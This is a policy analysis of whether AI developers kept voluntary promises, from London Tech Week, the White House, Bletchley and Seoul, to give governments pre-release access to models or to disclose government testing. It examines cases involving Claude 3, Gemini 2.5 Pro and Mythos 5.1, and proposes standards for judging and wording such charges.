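Stelling and colleagues published the score, the quotation behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 combinations of company and criterion, so outsiders can check their work. This is a good model for the record, which has far fewer cells and can include the same information for each one, along with an archived copy of each source. Cells marked "no statement" have no passage to quote, so they need a list of the documents searched and the terms used.

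They also complain that companies revise their safety policies without change logs, which makes it hard to tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise. Revisions to a public record of testing should be traceable too. Each edition should have a number and date, and old editions should stay online, so that someone who quoted "6 of 21" can show which edition it came from.

The log should separate corrections from updates. A correction fixes an entry that was wrong on the evidence public at the time, and an update adds something that came out later. The first edition already has three corrections, all to statuses that other public documents had seemed to support:

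| Cell | Old status | New status | What the search had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, UK | Ambiguous | Tested (B) | AISI's post of May 2026 |
| GPT-5, UK | Ambiguous | Tested (B) | The Future of Life Institute's indicator of November 2025 |
| GPT-5, US | No statement | Tested (B) | The same indicator |

All three moved towards "tested", and the lower bounds may well rise further in later editions as people search harder.

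Developers and institutes should see their own rows before publication and have a week or two to point out errors. They know which models were tested, and a company listed as "no statement" has an incentive to provide one. A reply should change the record only if it can be quoted publicly. Readers can't check a private assurance that "we did share it with the institute", so the status should not change until the company agrees to be quoted. If a company doesn't reply, its status should stay the same, and the notes should give the date of the request.

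## Judging a claim that a promise was broken

Even solid evidence that a government did not get a model before release doesn't establish that the developer broke a promise. Reporters, campaigners and lawmakers have accused developers of doing so several times since 2024. An accusation like this needs five things:

1. **A text:** the words of the promise, from the company or from a document it agreed to.
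2. **A party:** the accused company has to be one of those that made the promise.
3. **A scope:** the promise has to cover this model and this government.
4. **A deadline:** a date or an event, such as public release, by which the company had to act.
5. **Evidence of the failure:** proof that the company didn't act in time.

The record's status column helps only with the last of these. The other four depend on the wording of the promises, which is much vaguer than most accounts make it sound. It also matters whether a company promised to give a government access or only to say whether a government was involved, because proving a breach takes very different evidence in each case.

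### The promises of 2023

The earliest promise of access comes from *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), in which Sunak announced on 12 June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. The wording is the prime minister's, and nobody in the later debate produced a matching text from the companies. According to Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, the trade site Tech Monitor asked all three how the access would work, and only Anthropic replied. Anthropic said it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating, but did not repeat the pledge. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

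"Early or priority" is a loose phrase. Early access presumably means access before other people get it, but priority access could just mean better service on a model that is already on sale, and a company could choose to give either. Sunak also didn't say the pledge covered every model.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments to the Biden administration, which are published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, "drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases within scope. They also agreed to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations. The independent experts don't have to work for a government, and the reports don't have to name the evaluators.

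The accompanying fact sheet is firmer about timing than the red-teaming clause in the commitments themselves. In the fact sheet, the companies commit to testing "before their release" (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023, in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). The clause doesn't include those words, although the introduction to the commitments has similar ones. Anyone claiming a promise was broken should quote the commitments and treat the fact sheet as the administration's summary of them.

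The scope is harder to determine. The July text covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the company's own best. The September version could therefore cover a company's new flagship that the July text excludes because it trails a rival's. The word "current" in the July text is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models, the text covers practically every flagship since 2025. If it means the day of each release, the text covers only models more powerful than any other at that time.

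The commitments also last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. A company could argue that California's transparency law, in effect since the start of 2026, has replaced at least some of them.

### What happened at Bletchley

People most often cite the promise from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session on 2 November, lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. They and the governments present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Tests "should" take place before and after deployment. The statement doesn't name a model, set a date or oblige a company to hand anything over.

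It also leans towards each government testing its own companies' models. Governments recognised a growing role in evaluations of models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Another sentence preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries. Britain can cite that sentence as a reason for wanting access, but the sentence doesn't give Britain a right to access.

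Sunak's account on the same day was much stronger. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he called the outcome a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had. UKTN noted in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

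Later accounts followed the speech more than the statement. Six months later, the UK government referred to "groundbreaking agreements" with the companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that firms at Bletchley had agreed to open their models to UK AISI for testing before deployment. A reader relying on that article alone would think the companies had promised access to a specific government by a specific deadline.

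Sunak had a motive to make his summit sound successful, but he was also there, and he may have been describing an oral promise that went further than the statement. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "remains committed" to fulfilling voluntary commitments from both the Bletchley and Seoul summits. That makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that Bletchley produced no commitments, but it doesn't establish that early access for the British was one of them.

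### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the AI summit in Seoul, are the best text available to someone claiming that a company broke a promise. The UK government published them on its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations agreed to them at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Others had joined by February 2025, so anyone making a claim against one of those needs to check when the organisation joined. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy, also has the full wording.

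Three of the eight paragraphs matter here.

**Paragraph I** covers risk assessment, including before deployment. Assessments "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Possible evaluators include independent third parties, the companies' "home governments" and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for all five companies above is the United States. UK AISI could qualify as an independent third party or as a body that the US government deems appropriate, but a company can comply without involving it.

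In Paragraph VII, companies promise to be transparent with the public about how they carry out the first six paragraphs. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity is disproportionate to the benefit to society of disclosing it.

Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outside actors such as governments are involved in assessing the risks of their models. Read literally, the exception in paragraph VII doesn't apply to paragraph VIII. But paragraph VIII sets no deadline and doesn't specify whether a company has to explain this for each model or can describe its general practice once.

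| Promise | Access for a government before release | Saying whether governments were involved |
|---|---|---|
| London Tech Week, June 2023 | "Early or priority access" for Britain, in Sunak's words | None |
| White House, July 2023 | Outside red-teaming, not necessarily by a government | Reports on evaluations, with no duty to name the tester |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Collaboration on testing, with no named model or deadline | None that is specific |
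| Seoul, May 2024 | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Yes, "how, if at all" |

None of the four contains a clear written promise to give UK AISI a model before release. The American testing agreements might contain such a promise to CAISI, but neither side has published them.

### Politico's report of 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that Sunak's agreement was not working. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without letting UK AISI test it first. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not given the institute access either, according to four people close to the matter. Google DeepMind was the only company that had given it access.

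The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, repeated the story in its newsletter and argued that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. The newsletter also reported the companies' objections. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Others at the companies worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to releases.

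Readers of the newsletter then questioned whether the companies had ever made the commitment. One suspected that the promise had become firmer with each retelling. Another thought that an oral agreement was very likely, given Sunak's speech and the government's press release, and that the companies had violated its spirit. This reader accepted that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking a specific written commitment. A third suggested that the "agreement" was just the Bletchley statement, in which case the companies had not broken it.

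The accusers' best argument is that none of the companies denied the promise when Politico asked. Clark's remark sounds more like an excuse than a denial. But a company might also keep quiet because it is still negotiating with the institute or doesn't want to contradict a prime minister in public. The Center for AI Safety was right to rewrite its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully.

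The companies still deserve some criticism for leaving a misunderstanding that benefited them uncorrected, although this isn't the same as breaking a promise. They must have known that many people, including people in government, believed they had promised early access, and they could have corrected this with a sentence.

The accusation also combines three different cases. Claude 3 was already out, so any deadline tied to release had passed. OpenAI's and Meta's new models were not out yet, so both companies could still have shared them in time. It is fair to say that a company "has not given access" to an unreleased model, but the newsletter said all three had "failed to share their models" before deployment. The accusation is weakest against Meta, because Sunak's pledge of June 2023 did not include it.

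One participant in the online debate claimed that people at UK AISI and at one of the companies had told them privately that Politico's story was very wrong. This anonymous, second-hand remark is too weak to change the record. UK AISI's May 2024 progress report mentioned one pre-deployment test, which is what we'd expect if only Google DeepMind had cooperated.

The Seoul commitments can't be the promise that Anthropic is said to have broken, because they came out more than two months after Claude 3.

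### The lawmakers' letter of August 2025

The accusation over Gemini 2.5 Pro is better. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came out with the signatures of 60 British parliamentarians and now lists 63. It quotes paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments and objects that Google released the model without explaining what part governments had played in testing it. It also asks Google to do three things:

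- define deployment as the point when the public can use a model
- publish a timetable for its safety reports
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with exact dates

If Google did the last of these, its rows in the record would be nearly complete.

Google had signed the commitments, so neither their wording nor Google's participation is in dispute. The model was clearly a frontier model, because Google advertised that it beat rivals by "meaningful margins", as TIME noted. Whether a model counts as frontier isn't always so easy to establish. According to Nolan, when OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, it argued that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI had a reasonable case.

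The evidence of the failure is public. For five months, Google didn't explain in anything it published about the model whether a government had tested it, and it didn't answer when Fortune asked.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that UK AISI was among those that had checked its models. Google had several possible defences.

One poor defence is that the March release didn't count. Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that it was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that a model card would come with the production version. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described civil society's worry about this "novel way to release new models". But days before the interview, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users because it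 wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

A better defence is that paragraph VIII has no deadline. Google eventually explained, in a statement to TIME, that UK AISI got the model after release. The accurate charge is therefore that Google explained late, which depends on what delay is reasonable. Five months seems too long for a fact that Google already knew. A few weeks would have been debatable, especially since other companies had similar delays. Google published its first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after release, and OpenAI took just as long to publish its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool.

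Google could also argue that paragraph VIII requires only a general description of its practice. The wording allows this reading, but it's a bad one because a general description can mislead. Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models, so saying that UK AISI tests its models would have led people to believe that the institute had tested this one before release, which it hadn't. A company that shares only some models before release can't accurately explain governments' involvement without describing each model separately.

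The campaigners' other charge is weaker. PauseAI argues that Google "violated the spirit" of paragraph I, partly by not mentioning outside testing in its first report. But paragraph I is about assessing risks, not reporting on them, and it leaves outside evaluations to the company's judgement. Google also says it had tested the model.

The letter overstates Google's duty when it refers to tests "with input from" third-party evaluators, since the commitment says only "should also consider". It also says Google "refused to confirm" government involvement, but Fortune reported only that Google's statement didn't address the question. These errors don't undermine the main charge, but they give a company something easier to rebut.

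Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. xAI, another signatory, had released Grok 4 in July without any safety report. The letter is therefore good evidence about Google, but it is not evidence that Google was the worst offender.

On balance, Google broke its disclosure promise on the most sensible reading of it. Google has never said whether the American institute tested the model, so that part of the promise remains unfulfilled.

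### Mythos 5.1

UK AISI's director has acknowledged that the institute didn't receive Mythos 5.1, so the lack of access is better documented than it was for Claude 3. Anthropic appears in all four promises, but none of them obliged it to give the model to the UK government.

Kelly and Jones presented the exclusion mainly as a break with past practice, but a company that has voluntarily shared several models hasn't promised to share the next one. Anyone who claims that Anthropic broke a promise should check its published commitments and its memorandum with the British government, and quote the clause they think it broke.

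Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI. The Seoul text largely permits that arrangement, because it puts home governments first and lets them decide which other official bodies are appropriate. If the White House asked Anthropic to withhold models from UK AISI, then Anthropic's home government did not consider the institute appropriate for the time being.

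Suppose that a clear promise did turn up, for example in the memorandum. The White House request would then affect how much to blame Anthropic, but not whether it broke the promise. Two findings are needed:

- **Was there a breach?** A request from another government doesn't cancel a promise unless the promise allows for it.
- **Was there an excuse?** A senior official told Politico, as Stan relays, that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners got new models. After the June export directive, refusing would have been risky. However, nobody has shown that the request came before the release.

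The administration reportedly withdrew its request by 11 October, so the request can't easily excuse a later exclusion. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, would be a cleaner test of the company's own willingness to share models with the British, but the sources for its row still have to be searched.

A disclosure claim might be stronger than an access claim here too. Paragraph VIII applies to Anthropic as much as to Google, and Anthropic hasn't clearly explained whether any government tested Mythos 5.1. Somebody needs to search the whole system card before accusing it. Anthropic would also have a defence that Google lacked in 2025, because the American framework has confidentiality rules, and a company that accepts them may have promised its own government not to disclose what it promised in Seoul to explain.

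| Element | Politico's report (2024) | Lawmakers' letter (2025) | Mythos 5.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of promise | Access | Disclosure | Access |
| Text | Missing in writing, oral promise disputed | Proved | Missing in the four promises |
| Party | Disputed, weakest for Meta | Proved | Proved |
| Scope | Disputed | Model proved, duty for each release disputed | Disputed, and the Seoul text favours Anthropic |
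| Deadline | Disputed, only in Sunak's account | Missing, so "late" is a judgement | Disputed, only in Sunak's account |
| Failure | Reported for Claude 3, too early for OpenAI and Meta | Proved | Proved |

### Two ways of being wrong

An accuser can wrongly accuse a company that kept its promise or miss one that broke it. A wrongly accused company has less reason to keep its next promise, and other companies learn to keep their promises vague. If nobody notices a breach, companies can make promises without having to keep them.

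Different weak points in the record lead to each error. False accusations tend to come from:

- treating "no statement" as though it meant "access not given"
- dating a test by its publication
- quoting a promise from a retelling, as with Bletchley
- relying on one hasty article, such as Kelly's on the White House request

Missed breaches tend to come from:

- agreements that nobody outside can read, such as the American ones
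- institutes that don't confirm or deny tests
- statements that sound like early access but aren't, such as Google's August 2025 reply to Fortune
- cells that read "ambiguous" or "not yet searched" and stay that way

Stricter standards of evidence reduce false accusations but increase missed breaches. The made-up numbers from the formula for silent releases illustrate this trade-off. Suppose a company promised access for all 100 of its releases. The government tested 70 of them, and the company disclosed 56 of those tests. The company also admitted that 9 of the 30 untested releases were not tested. It made no statement about testing for the remaining 35 releases, of which the government had tested 14.

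Suppose the company also promised to say, for each release, whether the government tested it. Then it broke that promise for all 35 releases where it didn't say.

| Promise | When to accuse | Accusations | False accusations | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unless the company has disclosed a test | 44 | 14 | 0 |
| Access | Only if the company has admitted there was no test | 9 | 0 | 21 |
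| Disclosure | Whenever the company hasn't said either way | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Neither rule works well for the access promise. One produces 14 false accusations out of 44, and the other misses 21 of 30 breaches. For the disclosure promise, one simple rule finds every breach with no false accusations.

To show that an access promise was broken, an outsider has to prove that something didn't happen between a company and a government, both of which may have reasons not to discuss it. A broken disclosure promise is easier to prove because anyone can check whether the promised statement exists. The words "if at all" in paragraph VIII make silence a breach whether or not a test took place, so the accuser doesn't need to find out whether one did.

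The zeros in the table's last row assume a complete search, a deadline that has passed and a duty that applies to each release. Real cases don't always meet these conditions. The search is most likely to go wrong, because companies put these statements in odd places, so an accuser should ask the company first. Asking is also the right step for a row marked "ambiguous", because it requires much less evidence than accusing.

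A disclosure promise is also easier to keep without disclosing anything useful. A company can write that "external actors, including governments where appropriate" take part in its testing and claim to have explained their involvement. Whether that keeps the promise is a matter of judgement, so an accusation that the company broke it could again be false.

### Wording the charge

A charge should claim only what the evidence for its weakest element supports. For the three cases, that gives something like this:

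- **Claude 3:** Anthropic released the model without giving UK AISI early access, four months after Sunak had announced an agreement on testing before release.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** Google took five months to explain whether the British government had tested the model, although it had promised in Seoul to explain governments' involvement.
- **Mythos 5.1:** Anthropic did not give UK AISI the model before release, and no published promise clearly required it to.

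These are less exciting than "broke its promise", but a company would find them much harder to deny.

Most of the difficulty comes from how companies and governments wrote the promises, and better drafting would remove it. A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check its word could publish a sentence like this one:

> We will give the UK AI Security Institute access to each new flagship model at least 15 working days before anyone outside the company can use it, and we will state in the system card on launch day whether we did so.

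The promise names the company, the government, the models and the deadline. Under its second half, the company would tell readers on launch day whether it had kept the first half. If the company's home government later asked it to hold a model back, the company could report that it had not given access and, if allowed, explain why.
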